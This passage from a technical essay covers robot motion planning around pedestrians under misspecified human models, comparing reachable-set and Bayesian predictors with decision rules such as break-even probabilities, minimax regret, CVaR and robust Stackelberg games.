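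A person who walks straight ahead between the doorways is 96 centimetres to the side of that line after two seconds, and equally far from the line to B. That distance is more than five standard deviations with nine draws a second, but fewer than two with one. The number of draws per second can therefore decide whether the Bayesian predictor covers this person. It has much less effect on the restricted set, where walking straight ahead has a density of 0.25 at every moment, whichever goal the robot favours.

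A fixed state cutoff can also fail in the opposite case, when the prediction is too uncertain. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) calls this "probability dilution". The prediction spreads probability over so many states that each one falls below the threshold, so greater uncertainty makes plans less cautious. If a person is equally likely to be in any of 150 floor cells, each cell has a probability of 0.67 percent, and a planner with κ = 0.01 treats the whole floor as free. Dividing the floor into smaller cells has the same effect.

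A designer can avoid dilution by resetting κ for each prediction, so that the positions with probability above κ always hold a fixed share of the total. Bajcsy does this in one comparison. Resetting κ offers little help to the person walking straight ahead, because the predictor adds positions from most to least probable and reaches theirs close to last.

### Results in simulation

Bajcsy tested the restricted set and a Bayesian predictor on simulated walks with each kind of misspecification. Both predictors modelled two goals and assumed a standard deviation of 45 degrees. δ was 0.02. She averaged accuracy (whether the predicted set contained the person's true path) and conservatism (how much of the full reachable set the predicted set covered) over each walk.

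To test what happens when the model assumes the wrong level of optimality, she simulated people walking towards a modelled goal with five degrees of randomness, from perfectly direct to completely random. She ran 35 walks, seven from random starting positions at each level. The restricted set filled about 45 percent of the full set and was about twice as conservative as the Bayesian predictor. Its accuracy remained high at every level.

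She then fixed the starting position and simulated straight-line walks to seven unmodelled goals scattered around the plane. In the last test, the person always walked to the same modelled goal, but one of seven unmodelled obstacles, round or rectangular, blocked the direct route. Bajcsy ordered the results by how far each walk departed from the modelled behaviour. The Bayesian predictor's accuracy dropped as the departure grew, while the restricted set's accuracy stayed relatively high.

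In one of her examples, the person takes a detour around an obstacle, which misleads the robot as the spilled coffee did. The Bayesian predictor places most of its probability on positions towards the wrong goal. The restricted set is wider and contains the person's entire path.

In another example, the model describes the person's walk correctly. Both predictions then concentrate on the true goal, but the restricted set still includes positions towards the other goal in case the person deviates. The person never does on this walk, so a robot gains nothing by avoiding those positions, although the restricted set is still much smaller than the full reachable set.

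These results favour the restricted set when the model is wrong, but seven walks per condition is a small sample, and the simulated people follow simple rules and don't react to a robot. Bajcsy also compares only one setting of each predictor. Lowering κ would make the Bayesian predictor more accurate and more conservative, so part of the restricted set's advantage may come from being twice as large. A fairer test would compare accuracy with κ adjusted so that the two sets had the same volume. The arithmetic for the person walking straight ahead suggests that the restricted set would still do better with persistent deviations, because a Bayesian predictor would have to add a lot of other floor space before it covered that person's position. For random wandering, the restricted set's advantage might well disappear.

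Neither score measures what happens to the robot, and more accurate predictions don't always help it. Bouzidi and colleagues connected several predictors to two planners in a driving simulator and found that the predictors with the smallest errors on recorded data did not always produce the best driving. Consistency from one prediction to the next also mattered, as did how well the predictor suited the planner. In some cases a predictor with up to 86 percent fewer parameters did as well or better. (The other vehicles in these simulations replayed recorded movements and didn't react to the car.)

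The restricted set fails when the model gives the person's true action a probability below δ. If the robot knows of only one goal and δ is 0.02, the plausible headings extend to 114 degrees on either side of the direction to that goal. Someone who turns around to fetch forgotten keys walks directly away from the goal at 0.6 metres per second, but the rear edge of the predicted region moves that way at only about 0.25 metres per second. After two seconds the person is about 70 centimetres outside the prediction. Replanning starts the next prediction from the person's current position, but that prediction has the same error. In Bajcsy's example the robot's destination is behind the person, so anyone who turns back walks towards the space the robot needs.

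### One robot and one pedestrian

Bajcsy and her colleagues also tested the predictors on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, as it shared a test area with a real pedestrian. The task was the same as in the two-doorway example, but the pedestrian walked to an unmodelled goal midway between the two in the robot's model. A motion-capture system measured the pedestrian's position 200 times a second, so poor sensing probably doesn't explain the result.

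| Prediction | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor | Collided with the pedestrian |
| Restricted reachable set | Changed course early and reached its goal without a collision |
| Full reachable set | Made a large detour that took it out of the test area |

The Bayesian predictor kept predicting that the pedestrian would go to one of the modelled goals, and assigned too little probability to the space between them. Replanning did not correct this, because each new prediction repeated the error. With the restricted set, the planner treated walking straight ahead as plausible from the beginning.

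The trial shows that the failure can happen with a real person and an ordinary robot. It can't show how often, since it covers one scenario and Bajcsy doesn't say how many times it was run. She and her colleagues also chose a scenario that their method should handle well. If the pedestrian had gone to one of the modelled goals, the Bayesian predictor would probably have given the robot a shorter route without causing harm. Bajcsy describes the robot's paths but not its travel times, which would help in judging how much efficiency their method loses.

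### When the best guess is more robust

In one setting, a single best estimate is more robust to a wrong model than a full belief is. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can either follow a person's orders or do what it infers the person would prefer. The person is noisy-rational, so some orders are mistakes. A robot that can recognise these mistakes serves the person better than one that always obeys, if its model is good enough.

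One way to infer the preferences is a *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the set of preferences that makes the orders so far most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on this estimate takes the same actions whatever rationality parameter it assumes. They describe preferences by a list of weights w on the features of an action, φ(u). In the notation used here (theirs inverts β, so that a high value means randomness), the probability of ordering action u is

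P(u) ∝ exp(β w·φ(u))

Since β and w appear only as a product, a robot that assumes half the true β will estimate weights twice as large. Doubling every weight leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the robot picks the same action as it would with the true β. A robot that averages over its whole belief may pick a different action, even though averaging is the best policy when the model is right. The assumed β determines how far the orders move the robot from its starting belief, so a wrong value can change the average that the robot uses to choose.

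Similarly, in the two-doorway example, if the robot starts with equal beliefs, changing the assumed standard deviation changes how quickly it becomes sure of A, but never which doorway it considers more likely. The robot can therefore rely on the most likely goal, without knowing how erratic the person is, if it only has to decide which door to open. But to avoid a collision, it needs to know how far the person might stray from the most likely path, which depends directly on β and which the theorem doesn't help determine.

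It also covers only one form of misspecification. When Milli and colleagues removed some relevant features from the robot's model, which is roughly equivalent to leaving out a goal, the maximum-likelihood robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, and the robot still did better than the obedient one. They conclude that designers should err towards a richer model. For pedestrians, this would mean including more possible goals, although each one adds a dimension to the grid used to compute the restricted set.

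They also propose a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless, and for each one it checks whether preferences estimated from that order alone would have led it to do what the person said. With the right features they nearly always should, because some set of preferences makes almost any sensible order the best choice. If they often don't, the robot's model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were. Obedience is the cautious option here, and the robot continues it after the first ten orders only if there is evidence that the model is failing. The restricted set, in contrast, guards against plausible deviations before any such evidence appears.

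### Newer alternatives

Planners can also hedge against errors in the probabilities themselves. Börve, Murgovski and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Trajectory Planning with Learning-based Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control*, consider a person who chooses among a few known manoeuvres, such as braking or driving on at a crossing. The planner estimates the probability of each manoeuvre from n recorded examples, then prepares for the worst distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimate. For a simple two-choice model, the permitted divergence is

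r = (BR/√n) × (2 + √(2 ln(2/α)))

where B and R limit the size of the model's inputs and weights, and α is the accepted chance that the true distribution lies outside the range. Four times as much data halves r. To see what this means in practice, let BR = 1 and α = 0.05, and treat r as a limit for one particular crossing (strictly, it limits an average over situations). If the estimated chance that a driver won't brake is 10 percent, the planner has to allow for 48 percent with 100 examples and 20 percent with 10,000. With little data it is close to a worst-case planner, and as data accumulate it approaches one that knows the true probabilities.

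This avoids a fixed line between plausible and negligible actions, but the guarantee holds only if the learned model could represent the true distribution. The method also takes the list of manoeuvres as given, so its prediction leaves out anything a driver does that is not on the list, however large n becomes. It therefore addresses a shortage of data, but not Bajcsy's unmodelled goals and obstacles, which more data would not fix.

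The model may also be wrong because the person ignores the robot. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, add this possibility to the model as a yes-or-no variable. A concerned person weighs distance from the robot against progress to the goal, while an unconcerned one considers only progress and effort. The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which kind of person it faces. In its model, the person takes the best action half the time and otherwise picks at random from 25 velocities. Every velocity therefore has a probability of at least 2 percent, so a single surprising step can't make the robot certain which kind of person it faces.

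In a test of this, a slow wheeled robot and a person moved towards each other. The robot distinguished the two kinds of behaviour and kept a safe path in both cases, but its efficiency index (the sum over time of its squared distance from its goal) was 62 percent higher (worse) with the unconcerned person. That difference reflects the efficiency lost when the robot has correctly identified a person who won't make way. It doesn't measure the efficiency lost by guarding against an unconcerned person who turns out to be considerate, which is closer to what the restricted set's extra volume represents.

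The most direct recent measurement of conservatism involves no people. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) studies a planner that pushes a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block. A safety filter checks each proposed push and brakes if it predicts a collision. The filter receives a list of numbers into which a neural network has compressed the camera image. If the compression loses the block's position, a safe push and a dangerous one can look identical to the filter, which must then accept or refuse both.

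Mootz and colleagues group similar situations and pushes into cells and define the *overlap* as the share of safe pushes whose cell also contains a dangerous one. They prove that any filter that gives everything in a cell the same verdict must refuse at least this share of safe pushes to stop every dangerous one in the data. The overlap was about 96 percent for a compression trained only to predict the ball's next situation, and barely lower when training also included safety labels. It was about 45 percent for a separate network trained only on safety.

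They then trained a finer filter on each compression, with no cells, and set each to let through about 2 percent of dangerous pushes.

| Filter's input | Safe pushes refused in testing | Reachable goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | None | 72% | 48% |
| Trained for prediction | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Trained for prediction and safety | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Trained for safety alone | 19% | 72% | 7% |

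The table suggests why a percentage of volume, or of refused actions, is a poor guide to efficiency by itself. Refusing 19 percent of safe pushes caused no net loss of goals for the planner, while refusing 30 percent lost it almost half of them. The filter that allowed the most progress also allowed slightly more contacts than the other two, nearly all with walls.

The filter whose input had lost the block met the overall limit of 2 percent, but it let through 15 percent of the pushes that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 3 percent for the filter trained on safety alone. It met the limit because most dangerous pushes involved the walls, which it could handle. A pedestrian model that leaves out a common obstacle could similarly have good average accuracy but fail often near that obstacle.

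## When is the lost efficiency worth accepting?

The robot in the two-doorway room can take a wide route that avoids every plausible path, or a shorter one that avoids only the most likely path. To compare them, the planner has to measure delay and harm in the same unit. Suppose the wide route takes 3 seconds longer, and the robot's operator considers a collision as bad as 1,000 seconds of delay. (That might suit a light robot moving at walking pace. For a car the figure would be far higher.)

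### The break-even probability

Let c be the extra cost of the cautious plan, q the probability that the person deviates into the robot's shorter route, and L the harm if they collide. A deviation doesn't always end in a collision, because the robot may notice it and brake. If late braking prevents a share r of the harm, the shorter route has an expected loss of q(1 − r)L, and guarding is cheaper when

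q(1 − r)L > c

The two plans cost the same at the *break-even probability*, c/((1 − r)L). With c = 3 and L = 1,000 this is 0.3 percent if the robot can't brake in time, and 3 percent if r = 0.9. (The rule assumes that the wide route removes all of the risk. If it removes only 80 percent, the break-even probability rises by a quarter.)

The break-even probability is very sensitive to r when r is high. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the break-even probability from 3 to 30 percent. How well a brake works also depends on the situation. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake for cars that missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions when the vehicle ahead braked, but 24 percent of avoidable collisions when something crossed the car's path. A pedestrian who changes direction is more like the crossing case,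 where r could be at most about 0.76, even if every braking command came early enough to prevent all harm. The break-even probability would then be about 1.2 percent.

### Doubt about the model

The human model supplies an estimate of q, but the model may be wrong. Let η be the probability that it is wrong about this encounter, and q_other the chance of a harmful deviation if so. Then

q = (1 − η)q_model + ηq_other

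Suppose q_model is 0.001 and q_other is 0.2. A planner that fully trusts its model takes the shorter route, since 0.1 percent is below both break-even probabilities. Setting q equal to the break-even probability and solving for η gives the amount of doubt at which guarding starts to pay:

| q_other | Doubt needed without late braking | Doubt needed if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 4.1% | 59% |
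| 0.02 | 10.5% | No amount is enough |

At 1 percent doubt, the cases where the model is wrong already account for two thirds of q, so making the model more accurate about ordinary walks would change the decision very little.

q_other is hard to set because it has to cover chairs and spills that nobody thought to list. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, points out that decision theory assumes a complete list of possible states and doesn't address possibilities nobody has conceived of. Choosing a value for q_other is a way to act despite this, and a later section covers how far data can help to set it.

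*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) separates doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is right. In the room with two doorways, the belief in A and B expresses the first kind of doubt, and η expresses the second. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) also gives fear of misspecification its own parameter. A designer who keeps the two kinds of doubt separate can make a robot more cautious about goals missing from its model without changing how it weighs A against B.

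Another approach is to ask how wrong the model would have to be before the decision changed. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, review methods that perturb a model within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence and check whether the best action survives. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the divergence of a true rate q from the modelled rate of 0.001 is

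q ln(q/0.001) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/0.999)

The divergence is 0.0013 at the break-even probability of 0.3 percent and 0.073 at 3 percent. It measures the average evidence each encounter provides against the model. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, the robot would need about 2,300 encounters, on average, before the evidence favoured that rate over the modelled one by 20 to 1. At 3 percent, it would need about 40. Without late braking, an error too small to notice in a thousand encounters can therefore make the shorter route the wrong choice.

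### When the planner knows only a range

Suppose now that the designer won't commit to a value for η and knows only that q lies between 0.001 and 0.04, which corresponds to η between 0 and about 20 percent. Late braking works with probability r = 0.9, so (1 − r)L = 100.

| Plan | Cost if q = 0.001 | Cost if q = 0.04 | Worst cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
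| Shorter route | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The *maximin* rule picks the plan with the best worst case, so the robot guards. *Minimax regret* compares each plan with the best plan for the true q. Guarding loses 2.9 seconds more than necessary if q is 0.001, while the shorter route loses at most 1 second more than necessary, so the robot takes the shorter route. Expected value requires a prior over q. If the prior is uniform over the range, q averages 0.0205 and the shorter route loses 2.05 seconds on average, so the robot again takes the shorter route.

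Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, gives a well-known argument for expected value. Someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Under maximin, they should take the New York job however unlikely a crash is, because the worst outcome of flying is death. By the same reasoning, nobody should ever cross a street. Harsanyi argues that following maximin is reasonable only when it leads to nearly the same choices as maximizing expected utility.

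This is a strong argument against staying out of the full reachable set however much efficiency is lost. It is weaker against the maximin choice in the table, which uses the worst *probability* in a credible range to compute an ordinary average. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes the general form, where the decision maker considers a set of priors. Both maximin and minimax regret give the expected-value choice if the set contains only one prior, but they need no probabilities if it contains every possible prior, and maximin is then the rule Harsanyi attacks.

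The maximin choice in the table is also open to the objection that it can ignore relevant evidence. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) considers a choice between an option of known value and an uncertain one that might be worse. A maximin planner always picks the known option, whatever the evidence. The wide route always adds 3 seconds, so a maximin robot takes it whenever the top of the range for q is above 3 percent, even if new evidence favors lower values of q. In the same setting, a minimax-regret planner chooses as if it expected the midpoint of the range. If the bottom of the range is 0.1 percent, a minimax-regret robot guards once the top is above 5.9 percent. The two rules therefore disagree only when the top is between 3 and 5.9 percent, so getting the range right will usually matter more than choosing between them.

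Still, if the range is right, maximin guarantees that the expected loss won't exceed 3 seconds, and nobody has to defend a prior. An operator who has to answer for injuries to bystanders may reasonably want that.

Minimax regret doesn't need a prior either, and it counts needless caution as an error alongside needless harm. However, adding an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) links the rule to failures of this kind. Suppose q is 0.04 only on days when an event is on, and the robot could also use a back corridor, which costs 5 extra seconds on ordinary days but only 1 on event days, when its doors are open. On an event day the best plan now costs 1, so the shorter route has a regret of 3. The wide route's largest regret is still 2.9, and the corridor's is 4.9. Adding the corridor therefore makes the robot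 switch from the shorter route to the wide one, even though it doesn't use the corridor.

Expected value avoids this problem because the designer evaluates each plan without reference to the others. It does require a prior, and Manski prefers rules that do without one because the prior may not be credible. But here the designer only needs to judge whether the average q is above 3 percent, which doesn't require a complete prior. If q could only be 0.001 or 0.04, the designer would have to give the higher value a probability of at least 74 percent to justify guarding.

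Manski also shows that when the same choice arises many times, the minimax-regret solution is to split the cases between the two options. With these figures, a fleet would take the shorter route on 74 percent of trips and guard on the rest, which lowers the largest regret from 1 to 0.74. Splitting would also expose people in identical situations to different risks, which an operator might find hard to justify.

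### Chance constraints and averages over bad cases

Many robot planners use a *chance constraint*, a cap on the probability of a bad outcome, like the 1 percent collision limit that Fisac and colleagues set for their quadcopter. If late braking works by avoiding collisions, the shorter route has a collision probability of q(1 − r), and the robot should take it when that probability is below c/L, by the break-even rule. A chance constraint gives the same answer only if its limit equals c/L, which is 0.3 percent here. A fixed limit of 1 percent treats a collision as equal to 300 seconds of delay when the detour adds 3 seconds, and to 3,000 seconds when it adds 30.

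A chance constraint also doesn't account for how severe a collision is. If braking prevents no collisions but makes each one 90 percent less harmful, the expected loss falls by 90 percent but the collision probability stays the same. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, give an extreme example of the problem. One controller leads to a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Another leads to a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The *value at risk* at the 30 percent level is the lowest loss that the robot has at most a 30 percent chance of exceeding. It is 2 for the first controller and 1.99 for the second, so a robot using this measure picks the second.

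They recommend a family of measures that includes *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. If the shorter route's collision probability is below 5 percent, its conditional value at risk is its expected loss divided by 0.05. This divides the break-even probability by 20, to 0.015 percent without late braking and 0.15 percent with r = 0.9. A robot that estimates q at 0.1 percent would therefore guard without late braking, but take the shorter route with r = 0.9.

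Majumdar and Pavone explain these measures by imagining an agency that requires a deposit before a robot may operate. With q = 0.1 percent and no late braking, the deposit for the shorter route would be 1 second if set by expected cost, 20 seconds if set by conditional value at risk and 1,000 seconds if set by the worst case, compared with 3 seconds for the wide route. They reject the worst case for most purposes because a self-driving car that must never crash could never be driven.

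Aversion to bad outcomes is linked to doubt about the model, because any risk measure that satisfies four basic axioms equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For conditional value at risk at 5 percent, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as likely as the model does. A designer who uses this measure in effect allows for a true q as high as 2 percent when the model gives 0.1 percent.

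In distributionally robust optimisation, which Börve and colleagues' planner uses, the designer chooses the set of distributions directly. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls this set an ambiguity set. When the only outcomes are a collision and no collision, the set is a range for q. The calculation is then the maximin one above, and the robot guards if the range is 0.001 to 0.04. With more than two possible outcomes, the worst distribution puts as much probability on the most harmful ones as the set allows.

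*Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) shows how to build sets that shrink faster as samples accumulate when the uncertainty consists of independent parts. In the example, the robot would stop guarding once the top of the range fell below 3 percent.

### A budget for deviations

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, consider a plan that depends on n uncertain numbers, each within a known interval. A worst-case planner assumes that all of them take their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead set a budget Γ and require the plan to work if up to Γ of the numbers take their worst values, whichever ones those are. If the numbers vary independently and symmetrically around their expected values, the chance that a linear constraint fails is at most

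exp(−Γ²/(2n))

Suppose a delivery robot passes 100 people, each of whom delays it by 2 to 8 seconds, with an average of 5. Its expected total delay is 500 seconds, and its worst is 800. A schedule with Γ = 30 allows 590 seconds, and the chance of overrunning it is at most 1.1 percent. The operator gives up 90 seconds beyond the expected delay, instead of the 300 needed to cover the worst case. This loss is the "price" in the title. The next section covers a theorem about the corresponding loss in games.

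With a single person, the budget can only be 0 (the shorter route) or 1 (the wide one), so it adds nothing to the break-even rule. The budget is more useful in a crowd. Suppose ten pedestrians each have an independent 2 percent chance of stepping into the robot's way. The chance that at least one does is 18 percent, at least two 1.6 percent, and at least three 0.09 percent. If each increase in the budget adds 3 seconds and avoids a harm of 1,000, the robot should guard against any two people deviating together. If late braking prevents 90 percent of the harm, it should guard against any one person deviating.

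The budget assumes that deviations are independent, so it is a poor fit for one person's successive steps. A planner could allow for two unexpected steps out of five, but someone walking to the chair that the model omits would take five unexpected steps. People in a crowd may also deviate together, for example when they all step around the same spill.

### Likelihood without severity

The main objection to a likelihood threshold such as δ is that it ignores severity, so it treats a harmless deviation and a fatal one alike. The break-even rule instead gives each kind of deviation its own threshold (here with c = 3 and no late braking):

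| Consequence of ignoring the deviation | Harm, in seconds of delay | Guard if more probable than |
|---|---|---|
| The person has to sidestep | 10 | 30% |
| A bump from a light robot | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| A serious injury | 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

With a single threshold of 0.3 percent, the robot would make detours to save people a sidestep and ignore most of the rare events that could badly hurt them. Manski similarly criticises the use of statistical tests to choose medical treatments, because the tests fix the probability of one kind of error regardless of how much harm each error does. Regret, by contrast, is the probability of an error multiplied by the size of the loss.

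The objection is weaker when the robot uses the plausible set only to mark places to avoid, because guarding against a harmless step away from the robot loses no efficiency. Severity also doesn't affect the comparison if all collisions are about equally bad. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, define risk as expected severity and note that if severity is constant, calculating risk amounts to calculating the probability of a collision. Constant severity is a reasonable approximation for a small robot in a laboratory, but not for a car.

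Tolksdorf and colleagues cover each car with overlapping circles, for example at the front, middle and rear. Each pair of circles has its own severity function, so a front-to-side crash can count for more than a front-to-rear one. They multiply severity by probability and add this up over all the positions, directions and speeds that would produce a collision. In their example, severity is based on kinetic energy, and the calculation is fast enough for planning while driving. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) calculates expected severity from each road user's perspective. The choice of perspective matters for L because a collision that barely affects a car's passengers can kill a pedestrian.

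But expected severity depends on accurate probabilities, and the plausible set was used because the model's probabilities may be wrong. Such errors matter most for the most serious harms, where even very small probabilities can change the decision. Bajcsy's bell curve makes walking directly away from the goal about 3,000 times less likely than walking towards it, and there is no reason to think that people turn back that rarely, for example to fetch their keys. With a harm of 1,000,000 and q_other = 0.2, a doubt of 0.0015 percent justifies the 3-second detour, whatever the model predicts.

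If the robot followed the rule literally, it would then avoid nearly everywhere a person could physically go. It is often better to reduce L. If harm is proportional to kinetic energy, halving the robot's speed cuts the harm from hitting a stationary person to a quarter and raises the break-even probability fourfold.

Bansal and colleagues' equations could account for severity. They define the permitted actions as those for which some function of the action and the state exceeds δ. The function they choose is probability, but probability multiplied by severity would also fit the definition. However, their state describes only the person and the belief, while severity also depends on the robot's position and speed, so the grid would need several more dimensions. A designer could instead compute two sets, one with a moderate δ that the robot stays out of and a larger one with a very low δ in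 which it slows down.

### Repeated encounters

Repeating an encounter doesn't change whether guarding is worthwhile, because it multiplies both sides of the break-even rule equally. A robot that passes 1,000 people, with a 0.1 percent chance of a collision each time, has a 63 percent chance of at least one collision, but guarding every time would take 3,000 seconds and prevent an expected loss of only 1,000 seconds.

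Repeated encounters matter when a robot limits the probability of collision. A robot that keeps to a 1 percent limit in each encounter can have a 63 percent chance of at least one collision over 100 encounters. To keep the total below 1 percent, the limit for each encounter would have to be about 0.01 percent.

With conditional value at risk, the answer depends on whether the operator applies it to each trip or to the total. At the 5 percent level, the robot with the 0.1 percent risk should guard on any single trip, because collisions add an average of 20 seconds in the worst 5 percent of outcomes, while guarding adds 3. Over 10,000 independent trips, the losses partly average out. The worst 5 percent of totals average about 17 collisions, or 17,000 seconds, which is less than the 30,000 seconds guarding would add, so the robot should take the shorter route.

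Majumdar and Pavone discuss a related inconsistency, in which a plan looks too risky at the start even though it would look acceptable in every situation that could follow. They avoid this by applying the risk measure at each step to the immediate cost plus the risk assessed at the next step. They acknowledge that the resulting number is harder to interpret.

Averaging over many trips doesn't remove uncertainty about q itself. In the example where (1 − r)L = 100, taking the shorter route 10,000 times loses about 1,000 seconds in total if q is 0.001 and 40,000 if q is 0.04. A fleet that shares one human model repeats the same mistake on every trip until someone corrects it.

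### When caution causes accidents

So far the cost of guarding has been only lost time, but a cautious robot can also cause harm. If guarding leads to some other accident with probability g and harm H, the rule becomes

q(1 − r)L > c + gH

Suppose the cautious plan is a sudden stop that takes 3 seconds, and once in 500 stops somebody behind runs into the robot, causing harm equivalent to 1,000 seconds of delay. The expected loss from guarding rises from 3 to 5 seconds, and the break-even probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5 percent. More than one follower may be at risk. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) explains that reaction delays add up along a line of traffic, so the first car behind may stop in time while later ones collide.

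A driving simulation gives some idea of the size of this effect. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added an emergency brake to a self-driving system and ran it twice on the same 150 scenes, with these results:

| Number of scenes | First run, without and with the brake | Second run, without and with the brake |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 35 → 12 | 33 → 10 |
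| Hit from behind | 15 → 25 | 15 → 23 |

The brake removed about two thirds of the at-fault collisions, which suggests an r of about 0.66 in the first run. If being hit from behind is equally harmful, the ten extra cases reduce r to about 0.37, and the break-even probability for the shorter route falls from 0.9 to 0.5 percent. The brake's side effects therefore strengthen the case for guarding early. The simulator's scoring leaves out much of this harm, because a car that gets hit from behind only stops earning progress, while an at-fault collision reduces the score for the scene to zero. Hiratsuka and colleagues acknowledge that abrupt braking would be a hazard in traffic. They also tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so it may prevent fewer collisions elsewhere.

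*Vision Zero* (2019) explains that engineers set emergency brakes to give very few false alarms because a sudden stop is dangerous, even though the brakes then fail to respond to more impending collisions. It proposes braking earlier and more gently, with a limit on how abruptly the deceleration can change. A false alarm is then much less likely to surprise the driver behind, so engineers can set the system to respond to weaker evidence.

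## What does game theory say about the price of guarding against near-optimal responses?

In the examples of the break-even rule, the cautious plan simply cost 3 seconds. Game theory can say more about how this cost grows as a planner guards against larger human errors, at least in a *Stackelberg game*, where the follower sees the leader's strategy before replying. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, give a small example (the leader's payoff comes first in each cell):

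| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns 1 more from a than from b. If both chose at the same time, the leader would play a, the follower would play c, and the leader would earn 2. If the leader commits to b first, the follower's best reply is d, so the leader earns 3.

The leader can do even better by committing to a random mixture, where the follower sees the probabilities but not the outcome. If the leader plays a with probability x, the follower earns x from c and 2(1 − x) from d, so d is at least as good as c whenever x is at most 2/3. The leader earns 3 + x if the follower plays d and 1 + x if the follower plays c. The leader therefore does best by setting x to 2/3, which earns 3.67.

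This is the game's *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The leader picks the best strategy assuming that the follower chooses a best reply and breaks ties in the leader's favour. The assumption about ties matters here because the follower earns the same from c and d at x = 2/3. If the follower picks c, the leader earns only 1.67.

The usual defence of this assumption is that the leader can lower x very slightly, which makes d strictly better for the follower and barely reduces the leader's payoff. But d is then better by only a tiny amount, so a follower who slightly misjudges the probabilities may still play c. A cautious leader needs a larger margin, which reduces its payoff further.

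### Buying a margin

In the *robust Stackelberg equilibrium* of Gan and colleagues, the leader chooses the size of the margin in advance. For a leader's strategy x and a utility tolerance ε, the replies to guard against are

B(x) = { j : u_F(x, j) > max u_F(x, ·) − ε }

where u_F is the follower's payoff. These are the replies that cost the follower less than ε compared with the best one. The leader then picks the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff:

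R(ε) = max over x of [ min over j in B(x) of u_L(x, j) ]

The leader assumes the worst reply in the set, even if the follower isn't hostile, because the model doesn't specify which reply the follower will choose.

In the 2×2 game, c costs the follower 2 − 3x compared with d. To rule c out at ε = 0.3, the leader lowers x to 0.567, which earns 3.57. The *premium*, meaning the payoff the leader gives up compared with the ordinary optimum, is 0.1. Larger tolerances cost more:

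| Tolerance ε | Probability of a | Guaranteed payoff | Premium | Break-even chance of a slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 3.67 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.567 | 3.57 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 2 | 0 | 3.00 | 0.67 | 33% |
| Above 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 83% |

The last column applies the break-even rule. A slip to c lowers the leader's payoff by 2, so a premium of 0.1 is worthwhile if slips would otherwise happen more than 5 percent of the time. This assumes that the margin prevents every slip. If it prevents only some, it must cut their probability by more than 5 percentage points. At the ordinary optimum the follower loses nothing by slipping, so a rate above 5 percent is plausible.

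With the margin, the leader gives up some payoff so that the follower loses more by playing c and is therefore less likely to play it. If the follower plays c anyway, the harm is no smaller, since the cautious leader earns 1.57, slightly less than the 1.67 of the ordinary plan. A robot that keeps out of a restricted reachable set instead removes the harm and leaves the person's choice as it was.

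At ε = 2 the leader always plays b, and the follower then loses exactly 2 by playing c instead of its best reply. No leader strategy can make that loss larger. For any larger tolerance the leader can no longer rule out c, and since a is better than b against c, the leader switches to always playing a. The guaranteed payoff drops abruptly from 3 to 2. A payoff of 2 is the *maximin* value, the most the leader can guarantee against any reply, and also what the leader would have earned without committing first.

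### Why neither extreme will do

A leader might hope to avoid choosing a tolerance by using either the ordinary strategy or the maximin one. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which both do badly. The leader's payoffs are:

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

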